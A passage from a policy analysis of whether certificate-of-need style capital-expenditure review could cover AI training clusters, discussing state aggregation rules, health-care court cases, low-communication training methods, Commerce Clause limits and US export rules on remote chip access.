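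Splitting a run also makes it technically harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A run divided among five providers needs either very fast links between the sites or a training method that requires less communication. The published runs that used such methods over ordinary internet connections are at least roughly a thousand times smaller than the largest known training run.

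### What the rules add together

Aggregation rules use four main units: the project, the facility, a period of time, and a group of parties.

South Carolina's regulation, which Kittredge applied in *MRI at Belfair v. SCDHEC* (2011), assessed spending by project. It required the health department to use "common practice and common sense" in deciding what counts as a single expenditure. It barred applicants from splitting "what is really one expenditure" to avoid review, and barred the department from arbitrarily combining projects to bring them under review. The rule was flexible, but a buyer could not always predict how the department would apply it.

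North Carolina's rule for diagnostic centers adds up equipment costs by facility. The North Carolina General Assembly defines a diagnostic center as a freestanding "facility, program, or provider" whose diagnostic equipment costs more than $3 million in total, counting every item that costs $10,000 or more. Establishing one requires a certificate. The total covers equipment "utilized by the facility", so it includes both rented and owned machines, no matter when the facility acquired them. A radiology practice with $2.8 million of equipment could therefore need a certificate to add a $300,000 scanner, even if it bought everything else years ago.

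The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2537* (1999) treats transactions as a whole if the buyer plans them within twelve months of each other and they are parts of an overall plan for patient care. Two unrelated purchases in the same spring therefore remain separate. Mississippi also counts changes in hospital beds over two years, with a limit of ten beds or ten percent, whichever is less, so a hospital that added six beds one year and six the next would exceed it.

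The District of Columbia's code, in its 2021 edition, covers buyers who divide a cost among themselves. It applies to an acquisition by "2 or more persons acting in concert" if the total would have been a capital expenditure in a purchase at fair market value, even if no participant's share would reach the threshold alone. If three clinics each paid $1.5 million toward a $4.5 million machine, each share would be below the District's $3.5 million threshold for clinics, but the clause would count the full $4.5 million.

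Mississippi's equivalent clause applies when a service's capital expenditure "may have been split between separate parties". The state then considers everything the service requires. Unlike the District's clause, this one does not require the parties to have coordinated, so a regulator only has to establish what the service needs and what it costs.

| Law | Unit | What it adds together | Connection required |
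|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Project | Parts of what is really one expenditure | A case-by-case judgment |
| North Carolina | Facility | Diagnostic equipment costing $10,000 or more per item | Use by the same center |
| Mississippi, twelve-month rule | Period | Transactions planned within twelve months of each other | Parts of an overall plan |
| Mississippi, split outlays | Parties | Spending by separate parties | The same service requires it |
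| District of Columbia | Parties | Each person's share of an acquisition | The persons act in concert |

Mississippi's rule on split outlays is probably still in force. The Mississippi Legislature's 2024 bill *H. B. No. 1414* reproduces the rule, and the title of its 2026 bill *MS HB3* describes the latest change to the section containing the rule as an increase in the dollar thresholds. Since February 2026, the thresholds have been $3 million for major medical equipment, $10 million for other clinical projects and $20 million for nonclinical ones, according to the Mississippi State Department of Health.

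A proposed version of the Mississippi State Department of Health's *Mississippi Certificate of Need Review Manual* would make it easier to attribute split spending to the user. It defines "by or on behalf of" to include a lease, financing arrangement or contract undertaken "directly or indirectly for the benefit of a health care facility". OpenAI might have to apply for Abilene under this broad reading.

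### The Southern MRI dispute

A buyer can also stay below a threshold by dividing the costs that several machines share. Southern MRI did so at a new imaging center in Hilton Head, South Carolina. The state required a certificate for medical equipment if the total project cost exceeded $600,000. Southern MRI asked the health department to confirm that its MRI scanner would cost less than that.

The center would hold six machines, including the MRI scanner, a CT scanner and an x-ray unit. The department treated each machine as a separate project and assigned it one-sixth of the shared costs, which were for the leased building, some equipment and financing. On that basis, it found that the MRI project cost less than $600,000 and let Southern MRI go ahead. Two competitors, MRI at Belfair and Hilton Head Regional Medical Center, challenged the decision. An administrative law judge upheld it,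 and the competitors appealed.

They disputed the MRI's share of the common costs and the value of the building. The department had previously calculated the share both by number of machines and by clinical floor space, and used whichever produced the higher cost. A new employee then proposed that imaging centers divide by number of machines, while physicians' offices would still divide by floor space. The MRI took up 32.422 percent of the clinical space, almost twice the one-sixth share that the department assigned to it.

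South Carolina counted a leased building at its purchase price. Southern MRI's appraiser valued the property at $500,000, after deducting $30,000 for mold removal that the competitors said had cost $1,200. Thomas Pietras, Southern MRI's accounting expert, calculated a value of $634,500 from a purchase option in the lease. The competitors' appraiser valued the property at $775,000. The table shows how much of the building each combination would add to the MRI project.

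| Value of the property | Equal share (16.667%) | Share by floor space (32.422%) |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $83,333 | $162,110 |
| $634,500 | $105,750 | $205,718 |
| $775,000 | $129,167 | $251,271 |

Together, the two disputes could change the project's cost by about $168,000, or 28 percent of the threshold, without any change in what Southern MRI bought.

The state Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the competitors in April 2011. Accounting experts on each side had sworn that accounting principles supported only their own method, and Kittredge concluded that the principles did not give a single answer. He looked instead to the law's purpose of containing costs, which required a reasonable estimate of the project's "true cost". Equal shares did not provide one, because the department had described the center as "one big thing and five little things". Equal shares also gave buyers a reason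 to add cheap, unnecessary machines so that each expensive one would be assigned a smaller share.

The court rejected the equal shares, vacated the finding on the building's value, and sent the case back for a new calculation without deciding whether the MRI project exceeded $600,000. It did not prescribe a formula, because a buyer could also manipulate one based on floor space by putting inexpensive equipment in unnecessarily large rooms.

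The court let the department keep six projects and changed only how it divided their common costs, so the holding does not make all equipment at one site a single project. A developer that rents part of a cluster would face the same question of how to divide the cost of the shared network, power supply and building. Suppose the developer's chips are worth $800 million, and it shares another $600 million of infrastructure with five other tenants. An equal split brings the developer's total to $900 million. If it uses 40 percent of the site's chips, a split by chip count brings its total to $1.04 billion, above a $1 billion threshold.

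### Two other South Carolina centers

The $420,000 valuation of a Hitachi scanner comes from a different case, *MedQuest Associates, Inc vs. DHEC & InMed Diagnostic Services of South Carolina*, which involved the same threshold and also included testimony from Pietras. Judge John Geathers of the South Carolina Administrative Law Court ruled on it in August 2004. InMed leased the scanner for 36 monthly payments at a center in Myrtle Beach. It told the department that the scanner was worth $285,000 before tax, but it had earlier offered to buy the machine for $400,000, and the lease payments minus interest also came to $400,000. Geathers added sales tax to the $400,000 to reach his valuation.

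The other costs then decided the case.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hitachi scanner, with tax | $420,000 |
| Office unit | $122,500 |
| Office equipment | $61,259 |
| Miscellaneous | $10,925 |
| Attorney's fees | $4,597 |
| Total | $619,281 |

The total exceeded the threshold by only $19,281. Some of it came from systems that InMed used at several centers. For example, Geathers assigned Myrtle Beach one-sixth of the $25,787 cost of billing equipment. Equal division was less contentious there because the centers used the same system for the same purpose. Geathers ordered InMed to stop operating the MRI center until it had a certificate.

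By then the center had been open for more than 19 months, having begun MRI services on December 20, 2002, according to another order of the South Carolina Administrative Law Court. Southern MRI also built and opened its center while the competitors' challenge was pending. A late ruling can still prevent most of a hospital scanner's use because the scanner works for years, but a 145-day training run could be over before a regulator had added up the contracts.

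An earlier case shows how hard it is for a challenger to prove that purchases belong together. In *Trident Medical Center, LLC vs. DHEC*, which the South Carolina Administrative Law Court decided in January 2003, a hospital objected to a CT scanner at a neighboring imaging center owned by Tricom. The scanner cost $249,150 and the center's other equipment cost about $513,000, together exceeding $600,000. Less than six weeks after DHEC cleared the scanner, Tricom asked it to clear a mobile MRI unit costing $479,040. In June 2001, Tricom's parent company applied for a certificate for a fixed MRI scanner costing $1.8 million.

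The department counted several machines as one project when a hospital bought them but not when an imaging center did. Judge Ralph King Anderson III found no basis for this distinction and held that the department must examine each expenditure individually, whoever the buyer was. He nevertheless treated the CT scanner as a separate project because the hospital had not shown a close enough connection with the other purchases. He relied partly on an accountant's testimony that accounting principles required a separate calculation. That part of his reasoning looks weaker after Kittredge's opinion.

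### Why training chips have to communicate

Southern MRI's scanner could work without the x-ray unit next door, but the chips in an ordinary training run depend on one another much more. This limits how freely a developer can divide a run between sites.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Developers usually divide the chips into many groups and give each group a full copy of the model and a different batch of data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same change to every copy before the next step, so if one group is late, the others have to wait.

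A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips within each group also split their copy of it. They exchange intermediate results many times in every step, which requires extremely fast connections over short distances. In practice, a developer splits a run between sites by keeping at least one complete copy at each site and exchanging only the averaged changes.

Those exchanges are still large. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and trains for 145 days in one million steps, or one step every 12.5 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each set of changes contains two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

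16 trillion bits ÷ 12.5 seconds = 1.28 trillion bits per second

Each site would have to send at least that much and receive a similar amount. At 100 billion bits per second, each exchange would take 160 seconds, almost 13 times as long as the step.

A company can solve this by building or leasing enough fiber. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training across several data centers, with copies of the model synchronized at every step. Google owns the chips and controls the network between its sites. Five unrelated providers would first have to agree on the links, and the developer would have to pay for them.

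### Methods that need less communication

The best-known alternative is Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without contacting the others, then sends out the total change in its parameters. The method averages these changes, updates a shared model with the average, and returns that model to every site for another round.

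With 500 steps between exchanges, the chips in the example would compute for 6,250 seconds for every 160 seconds of transfer. Even if they all sat idle during the transfer, they would lose only about 2.5 percent of their time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less from the same computation. Douillard and colleagues found little such loss in their tests. Eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters.

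Later work has tested larger models and reduced the bandwidth further. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Douillard and colleagues sent the parameters in portions while training continued, instead of all at once, and reported similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (2025), Charles and colleagues trained models of up to ten billion parameters and found that the method compared more favorably with ordinary training as models grew. That trend suggests the method could work for frontier models, which are much larger, but they did not test it on them.

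The largest public training runs on computers with unrelated owners are still small. A common rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with a run of 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP | About 8,000 times smaller |
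| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 1.1 trillion | About 5×10^23 FLOP | About 1,000 times smaller |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines spread over three continents, using at most 14 eight-chip servers at once. It reported that the chips spent 83 percent of their time computing when the servers were spread worldwide and 96 percent when they were all in the United States. A run on 100,000 chips would use almost 900 times as many chips, so these percentages are only a rough guide to losses at that scale, where failures would also be much more frequent.

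For a frontier developer, large, well-connected sites are a more relevant comparison than volunteers on the internet. In 2025 Epoch AI studied a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run spread over about two dozen American sites connected by dedicated fiber, and concluded that it would be feasible without a large increase in time or cost. Five sites with 20,000 chips each would be a much smaller project. No published run of that size has used five separate providers, but the obstacles seem to be mainly cost and coordination.

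Some stages of training are easier to divide between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from those that score well. The chips that produce the answers need an updated copy of the model only occasionally, so they can be far from the chips that do the learning. A law that adds up the equipment for one training run would have to specify whether it includes the chips that produce the answers.

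In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś and colleagues call the regulatory problem "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. They warn that low-communication training methods could make structuring easier. They distinguish a company that connects several large clusters from a public project that draws on many volunteers. The company is the relevant case for capital-expenditure review, because each of its clusters still costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

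### Five providers and one run

A hypothetical developer wants to perform 5×10^26 FLOP, about the estimate for Grok 4, under a law with a $1 billion threshold. The developer rents 100,000 chips, 20,000 from each of five providers, and each chip sustains 4×10^14 FLOP per second.

5×10^26 FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 4×10^14 FLOP per second) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

20,000 chips × $40,000 = $800 million for each provider

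5 × $800 million = $4 billion in total

Each contract is $200 million below the threshold, while the five together are four times above it.

If splitting the run lost 10 percent of the chips' output, the run would take about 161 days instead of 145. At the earlier example's rent of $6 million a day, the extra 16 days would cost about $96 million, plus the price of the network. A developer that expected review to take six months might accept that cost, but one that expected it to take two weeks would have little reason to split the run.

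The result also depends on what the law counts as equipment. Adding networking and storage to the servers would bring each contract to exactly $1 billion. Counting the full cost of deployment would bring each to $1.25 billion, and all five would need approval even without an aggregation rule. The developer could still avoid approval by splitting the project among seven providers, so a higher valuation makes splitting harder but does not prevent it.

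Real contracts are much larger than those in the example. The equipment at each of the sites Anthropic is taking from Lambda and Nscale is probably worth far more than $1 billion. Anthropic already uses many providers, apparently because no single one can supply enough capacity. For a company of Anthropic's size, the fourth premise would fail at most plausible thresholds even without an aggregation rule. Such a rule matters more for a developer near the threshold, or under a law that sets the threshold very high.

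### Which rules would join the contracts

The following comparison assumes that an AI law adapts each rule by replacing medical equipment with chips and patient care with model training.

| Rule | Would it join the five contracts? | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, one expenditure | Probably | Whether each cluster has its own purpose |
| North Carolina, equipment at a facility | No, if the facility is a data center; yes, if it is the developer's training program | What counts as the facility |
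| Mississippi, twelve months | Yes, if the developer planned the contracts together | When it made the plan |
| Mississippi, split outlays | Yes | Which equipment the run requires |
| District of Columbia, acting in concert | Uncertain | Whether one buyer with five sellers is a group |

Mississippi's rule on split outlays fits best. If the run requires 100,000 chips, the state would count $4 billion, regardless of how many companies bought the chips or whether they knew about one another. The developer might reply that the run doesn't require all of them, since 20,000 chips could finish it in just under two years. A regulator would do better to count the equipment the developer plans to use than the minimum the run could be done with.

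The twelve-month rule would also treat the contracts as one project in most cases. The chips have to work at the same time during a 145-day run, so the developer would normally arrange for them together. But it could argue that it signed one contract two years earlier for a different purpose. The law could avoid that dispute by counting all capacity the developer holds when the run begins, regardless of when it signed each contract.

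Under the District's clause, a regulator would first have to identify "2 or more persons" making an acquisition. The developer is one person, and each provider may have bought its chips for its own business. The regulator's best argument would be that the providers agreed to connect their sites for the run. But if they only sold capacity and the developer arranged the connections, they might not know they were taking part. A rule could cover this case by adding together all acquisitions "by or for" the same user, whether or not the sellers coordinated.

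North Carolina's wording could lead to opposite results. Five data centers in different counties are five facilities, each with $800 million of chips. But the statute also refers to a "program", and a developer's training program uses all five. The phrase "utilized by the facility" would help the regulator, because the developer uses the chips without owning them.

The outcome under South Carolina's rule would depend on the evidence. The chips would be training one model and exchanging updates throughout the run, which is a much closer connection than the shared printer and display system at the Tricom center. The developer could still show that each cluster was useful alone and that it had rented all five for several projects. If the regulator had to prove otherwise without seeing the training plan, it could lose as the hospital did.

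### What the regulator would need to know

No single provider could report the information that matters most. Each knows its own contract, and perhaps that the developer has asked for a fast connection to another site, but the total is usually visible only to the developer. The regulator would need from it:

- all its current and planned contracts for computing capacity, with the number and type of chips, the location and the dates;
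- the planned size of the training run and which clusters will take part;
- the network connections between those clusters;
- the cost or market value of the equipment, including the developer's share of common infrastructure.

Reports from providers would let the regulator check the list. If five providers each report an $800 million contract with the same developer for the same months, the regulator has reason to ask about a common project even if the developer has reported nothing. Providers would need to report contracts well below the $1 billion review threshold, because a reporting duty that began there would miss all five.

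South Carolina's practice suggests how to handle a developer that claims to be below the threshold. When the department cleared InMed, it warned that the decision would no longer be valid if the proposal changed or the cost reached $600,000, according to the South Carolina Administrative Law Court. An AI regulator could clear a 20,000-chip cluster on condition that the developer did not combine it with others for one run. The developer would have to return to the regulator before connecting the clusters, when a refusal could still prevent the run.

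### Totals that cover too much

An aggregation rule could add up everything a developer rents. Developers then couldn't avoid review by splitting contracts, but a large developer would need approval for every contract it signed. At $40,000 a chip, the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 is worth about $48 billion, so Anthropic would already be far above the threshold.

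Adding together all of a company's compute contracts might suit a law meant to limit its total capacity. But if the law is concerned with particular training runs, the regulator would also be reviewing capacity for customer service and small experiments, much as the South Carolina department combined unrelated machines at hospitals. Counting only equipment for the same run would be more precise. However, a developer that treats its compute as one shared resource may not know months ahead which clusters a run will use, so the regulator might have to accept a range and require an update before training starts.

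Exempting contracts below a minimum value would reduce paperwork. North Carolina's $10,000 floor for diagnostic equipment is one-third of one percent of its $3 million threshold. The same proportion of $1 billion is about $3.3 million, or roughly 83 chips at $40,000 each. A developer would need about 1,200 contracts of that size to assemble 100,000 chips, and few developers would attempt a frontier training run that way.

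Even a perfect aggregation rule would leave slow runs unreviewed. A developer that rents one $800 million cluster for two years can perform the same 5×10^26 FLOP as the five clusters do in 145 days, and its equipment is never worth more than $1 billion. If chips became twice as fast at the same price, that run would take about a year. A threshold based on equipment value therefore limits how quickly a developer can train without approval, but not how much computation it can eventually use.

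## Operators and clusters outside the jurisdiction

A developer could also avoid review by training where no review law applies. The fifth premise of the escape argument, that a law does not reach a cluster outside the jurisdiction, is mostly right when the cluster is in another state or country, because existing laws review equipment and services in a particular place. The premise is wrong when an outside company brings equipment into a state with a review law, because health-care regulators count equipment regardless of where the company bought it.

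A legislature could try to reach clusters outside its jurisdiction by attaching the duty to the developer or its model. A US state that did so would face constitutional limits. A national government has more power, but it would still have to find out what happens inside foreign data centers.

### Outside companies with equipment inside the state

Mississippi's law is the clearest on outside spenders. It counts capital expenditure for facilities and equipment "to provide services in Mississippi", regardless of where the spending occurs or the spender is domiciled. This wording appears in the Mississippi Legislature's 1999 bill, and the legislature kept it unchanged in the 2026 act that raised the thresholds. The governor signed that act on February 4, according to Page (2026) in *Dispatch from the Dome*, and it took effect on passage.

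Suppose a Tennessee company buys a $3.5 million scanner in Memphis and installs it at a clinic in Jackson, Mississippi. Mississippi counts the full price, which exceeds its $3 million threshold for major medical equipment, even though the clinic bought nothing and the purchase took place in another state.

North Carolina's regulator reached a similar result without an express clause in the Hope case, where both the provider and its purchases were outside the state. Fitzgerald accepted that the law does not govern transactions elsewhere, but wrote that it applies when any person offers or develops a new health service within North Carolina. On that view, a company can buy equipment anywhere and needs a certificate only when it sets out to use it in North Carolina.

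Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia would be an easy case for an AI law that used either approach, because the chips would be in the state even though Nscale and Anthropic are based elsewhere.

If a legislature copied Mississippi's phrase "services in Mississippi" for AI, its reach would be open to dispute. A scanner in Jackson scans people in Jackson, but a cluster there might train a model for a San Francisco company and have no local customers. The cluster's owner could argue that it provides the service in California, where the customer receives it. States already disagree on this point when they tax business income. Some assign a service to where the seller does the work, and others to where the customer benefits.

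Some sites also straddle a border. SpaceX's Colossus II cluster is in Memphis, Tennessee, but gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, supply some of its power. A Mississippi law that counted all equipment located in the state, whomever it served, would cover the turbines. The chips would be covered only if Tennessee had a similar law.

### Why distance matters less for a cluster than for a scanner

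Health-care review depends heavily on place. Mississippi plans by geographic area, and its statute counts residents of the area a project would serve as "affected persons" in a review.

Even a short move can affect whether a project needs review. Under the 1999 bill, a hospital needed a certificate to move major medical equipment more than 1,320 feet from its main entrance, even if the move involved no capital expenditure. The 2026 act limits the University of Mississippi Medical Center's academic exemption to an area of Jackson defined street by street.

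A developer can use a distant cluster by sending it data, whereas a patient has to travel to a scanner. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes a token, and a link that carries 100 billion bits per second can move it in 80 minutes. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel by fiber from San Francisco to Abilene, Texas, and back, a delay that the engineers managing a run would hardly notice.

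A California law modeled on North Carolina's would probably not cover OpenAI's use of the Abilene campus, because the equipment is in Texas, even if OpenAI's engineers direct the training from San Francisco. Fitzgerald's broad phrase about acquiring "the ability to provide services" would not help much, because he was describing equipment that Hope would use in North Carolina.

Mississippi's wording gives a regulator a slightly stronger basis for reaching equipment outside the state. It refers to equipment "to provide services in Mississippi" without requiring the equipment itself to be there, so a regulator could argue that a cluster in Louisiana counts if it serves people in Mississippi. But the clause is part of the definition of a capital expenditure, which determines what spending the regulator counts when someone proposes a service in the state. It does not clearly make a project elsewhere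 reviewable.

### Office, staff or model as the link

A state that wanted to review distant clusters would need to name some other connection with the developer.

| Link to the state | What the law would cover | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Large training runs by companies based in the state, wherever the chips are | Move the headquarters |
| Staff | Large runs that people in the state direct | Have engineers elsewhere manage the run |
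| Released model | Models offered in the state after a large run | Keep the model for internal use, or withhold it from the state |

A headquarters rule would initially work well in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based. The law could cover a company's whole corporate group, so that signing compute contracts through a Nevada subsidiary would not avoid it. But Oracle announced its move from California to Texas in 2020, and Tesla followed in 2021, so AI developers could leave too. In most other states, a headquarters rule would cover no frontier developer.

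A developer can't easily relocate its researchers, which might make a link based on staff stronger, but it is hard to decide how much local work should be enough. If a team in Seattle starts a run and one engineer in Oakland repairs a fault, California would have a weak claim to review the whole cluster. If the law required the main decisions to be made in the state, the developer could avoid review by moving the small team that makes them and leaving everyone else where they were.

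A developer that wants customers in a large state would have the most trouble avoiding a rule tied to where its model is offered. California, for example, could prohibit companies from offering a model there unless a regulator had approved the training cluster in advance. The developer would then have a reason to apply for approval before training, even if it trained in Texas.

However, the state's only sanction would be to keep the finished model out of its market. It could not stop the training run or prevent the developer from using the model internally. The rule would also work more like a product law than a capital-expenditure law, because the duty would depend on the sale of a model.

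### The bar on discrimination between states

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not legislated, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that favors local businesses over outside competitors is almost always invalid.

A review law would probably fail this test if it required approval for clusters rented in other states but exempted similar clusters at home. A state might write such an exemption to attract data centers. A law whose text treats both equally might still fail if the regulator rejected a cluster in Texas because providers in its own state had spare chips.

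The Supreme Court struck down a decision of that kind in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State had refused a certificate for a bus line between Portland and Seattle because other carriers already served the route adequately. The Court held that the state could regulate interstate buses to make its roads safer or conserve them, but could not exclude one to prevent competition.

The case is old, but it is a serious problem for a state that wants to apply a need test to remote compute. Under certificate-of-need laws, regulators consider whether existing capacity is sufficient, which is close to the question Washington asked. A state would be legally safer if it judged whether a training run was dangerous and did not try to regulate how much computing capacity other states have.

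### *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*

States have more freedom to regulate products sold within their borders, even when the rules affect production elsewhere. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. They did not claim that the law favored California's farmers.

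The Supreme Court rejected a broad rule against state laws with extraterritorial effects. It read its earlier cases as mainly about laws that discriminated against other states. A ban on selling models trained on unapproved clusters would resemble California's pork law, because it would regulate sales within the state based on how the product was made.

Directly regulating a training run in another state would be riskier. The Court distinguished laws that directly regulate outside transactions by people with no connection to the state. A California law requiring approval for every large run in Texas would come close to that description. A duty limited to companies based in California has a better chance, since they clearly have a connection, but *Ross* does not settle whether a headquarters is enough to let a state license what a company does elsewhere.

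Lower courts still enforce some territorial limits. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a block on a Minnesota drug-pricing law because the law controlled prices in sales outside the state. A developer could make a similar argument about a compute contract that a Texas provider signs and performs in Texas.

Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost under this test too, but the Justices disagreed about why, and six of them would keep the test for laws that do not discriminate.

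A developer could argue that one state's six-month review would delay a model for customers in all fifty states. The state could reply that a dangerous model would also harm its own residents. That reply is much stronger for a safety review than for a limit on capital spending, because Californians would gain little from there being fewer chips in Texas.

### Virginia's certificate-of-need law

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland, West Virginia and the Carolinas, considered these limits in *Colon Health Centers v. Hazel*. Two medical companies from outside Virginia wanted to open clinics there with CT and MRI scanners. They argued that the state's certificate requirement protected Virginia's existing providers from outside competition.

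In 2013, the court rejected their Fourteenth Amendment claims, including due process and equal protection. It revived their commerce claim because the trial judge had dismissed it before anyone could gather evidence on how the law worked in practice.

The companies lost on that evidence in 2016. The court found that they had not shown that the law discriminated against other states in purpose or effect. The law could favor established providers without favoring Virginians, because an established provider could come from anywhere. The court also found that the burden on interstate commerce did not clearly exceed the benefits Virginia claimed.

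In *Walgreen v. Rullan* (2005), the First Circuit struck down another certificate law, Puerto Rico's requirement for pharmacies. Most existing pharmacies were locally owned and had not needed a certificate, and they could oppose applications from new competitors. A state's compute review law could be struck down for the same reason if it exempted existing clusters, most of them locally owned, and let their owners object to new ones.

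*Colon Health* helps a state that wants to review an outside company's cluster within the state's borders. It provides little support for reviewing a cluster elsewhere, because both companies in the case wanted to put their scanners in Virginia. The court had no reason to consider a scanner in Maryland that Virginians might travel to use.

A state that tries to review operators or clusters outside its borders may also have to defend that review against the federal government. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one ground for a challenge.

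Congress could remove the problem, since the dormant Commerce Clause limits the states, not Congress. It could create a national review or authorize states to review clusters outside their borders. It could also press every state to adopt its own review law, as it did for health care in 1974. If nearly every state complied again, a developer would gain little by moving a cluster across a state line.

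### Renting chips in third countries

A national law can cover every state, but a developer can still rent a cluster abroad. American export controls on AI chips are the closest test of whether a government can regulate that kind of access. They are useful evidence of how a company can use chips it doesn't own. But their purpose is national security and they work by licensing particular goods and uses, so they are not evidence of how capital-expenditure review would perform.

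Before November 2026, American rules generally restricted shipments of advanced chips to China and to companies headquartered there. Those companies could still use the same chips by renting capacity in other countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for the export rules, had advised that they did not cover the sale of computing capacity. BIS reasoned that the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS thus accepted an argument much like the one that bought capacity is not an acquisition.

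Journalists have documented several such rentals. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that their employer could train a model on about 300 rented servers. Later that year, it reported that a data center in Indonesia had obtained about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai company. Neither customer had to own the chips or bring them to China.

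The evidence about Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is weaker. The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The article also cites reports that Moonshot sought access through data centers in Europe.

### The guidance of May 2025

BIS narrowed the gap in a May 2025 policy statement, which warned that exporters might need a license to send chips to a foreign cloud provider. The warning applied if the exporter knew that the provider would use the chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. At the same time, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration.

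A Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot in Malaysia did not meet the second condition. The policy statement therefore made some remote training subject to licensing because of the model's purpose, not because the customer had gained control of a large cluster.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

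The central provision requires a license to export, reexport or transfer covered chips for use in a data center if the party making the transaction knows that the data center provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes.

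For an H100, the calculation is roughly:

990 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 units a chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At $40,000 each, 750 H100s are worth $30 million. If each sustained 4×10^14 FLOP per second, they would need about 53 years to match the estimated computation for Grok 4. The threshold is far below the size of a frontier cluster, and it covers many smaller projects. The Malaysian and Indonesian rentals would both have exceeded it, if each Malaysian server held the usual eight chips.

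The rule addresses several workarounds that a capital-expenditure statute would also have to consider. The table draws on Morrison Foerster and on National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

| Way around a rule on hardware | Treatment under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Rent the chips instead of buying them | Measures the computing power provided to the customer, whoever owns the chips |
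| Rent through another company | Covers indirect access through an intermediary |
| Divide the capacity among sites | Adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads |
| Change the customer after the chips arrive | Requires a license for a later change to a restricted use |
| Use a data center in a third country | Applies to covered chips worldwide |

The export rule's provision on later changes is especially relevant to rented compute. A data center in Malaysia might install chips for a Japanese customer and later rent them to a Chinese one. A law that reviews capital spending would not cover that change, just as it would not cover SpaceX taking back Anthropic's chips. The export rule requires the operator to get a license first.

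The aggregation rule is less complete. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to work as one, and advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs qualify. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. It would have trouble using them for one tightly coupled run, but could use them for separate experiments or serving customers.

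BIS depends on what sellers and operators can learn about their customers. Exporters must keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether restricted companies own or control its customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before it ships the chips. A company that hides behind several intermediaries could still deceive an honest exporter.

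The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, according to The Vanguard USA. It also seems to leave out chips that stay in the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to deal with Chinese customers of American cloud providers. Even that bill would only allow providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

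A separate part of the rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. It exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Licensing by country is a simpler way to control foreign clusters, but it burdens local companies that have no Chinese customers.

Private contracts may impose further limits. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. For a large provider, this limit is much looser than the federal threshold. A company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's policy, about 65 times the number that triggers the license requirement.

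### Doubts about legal authority

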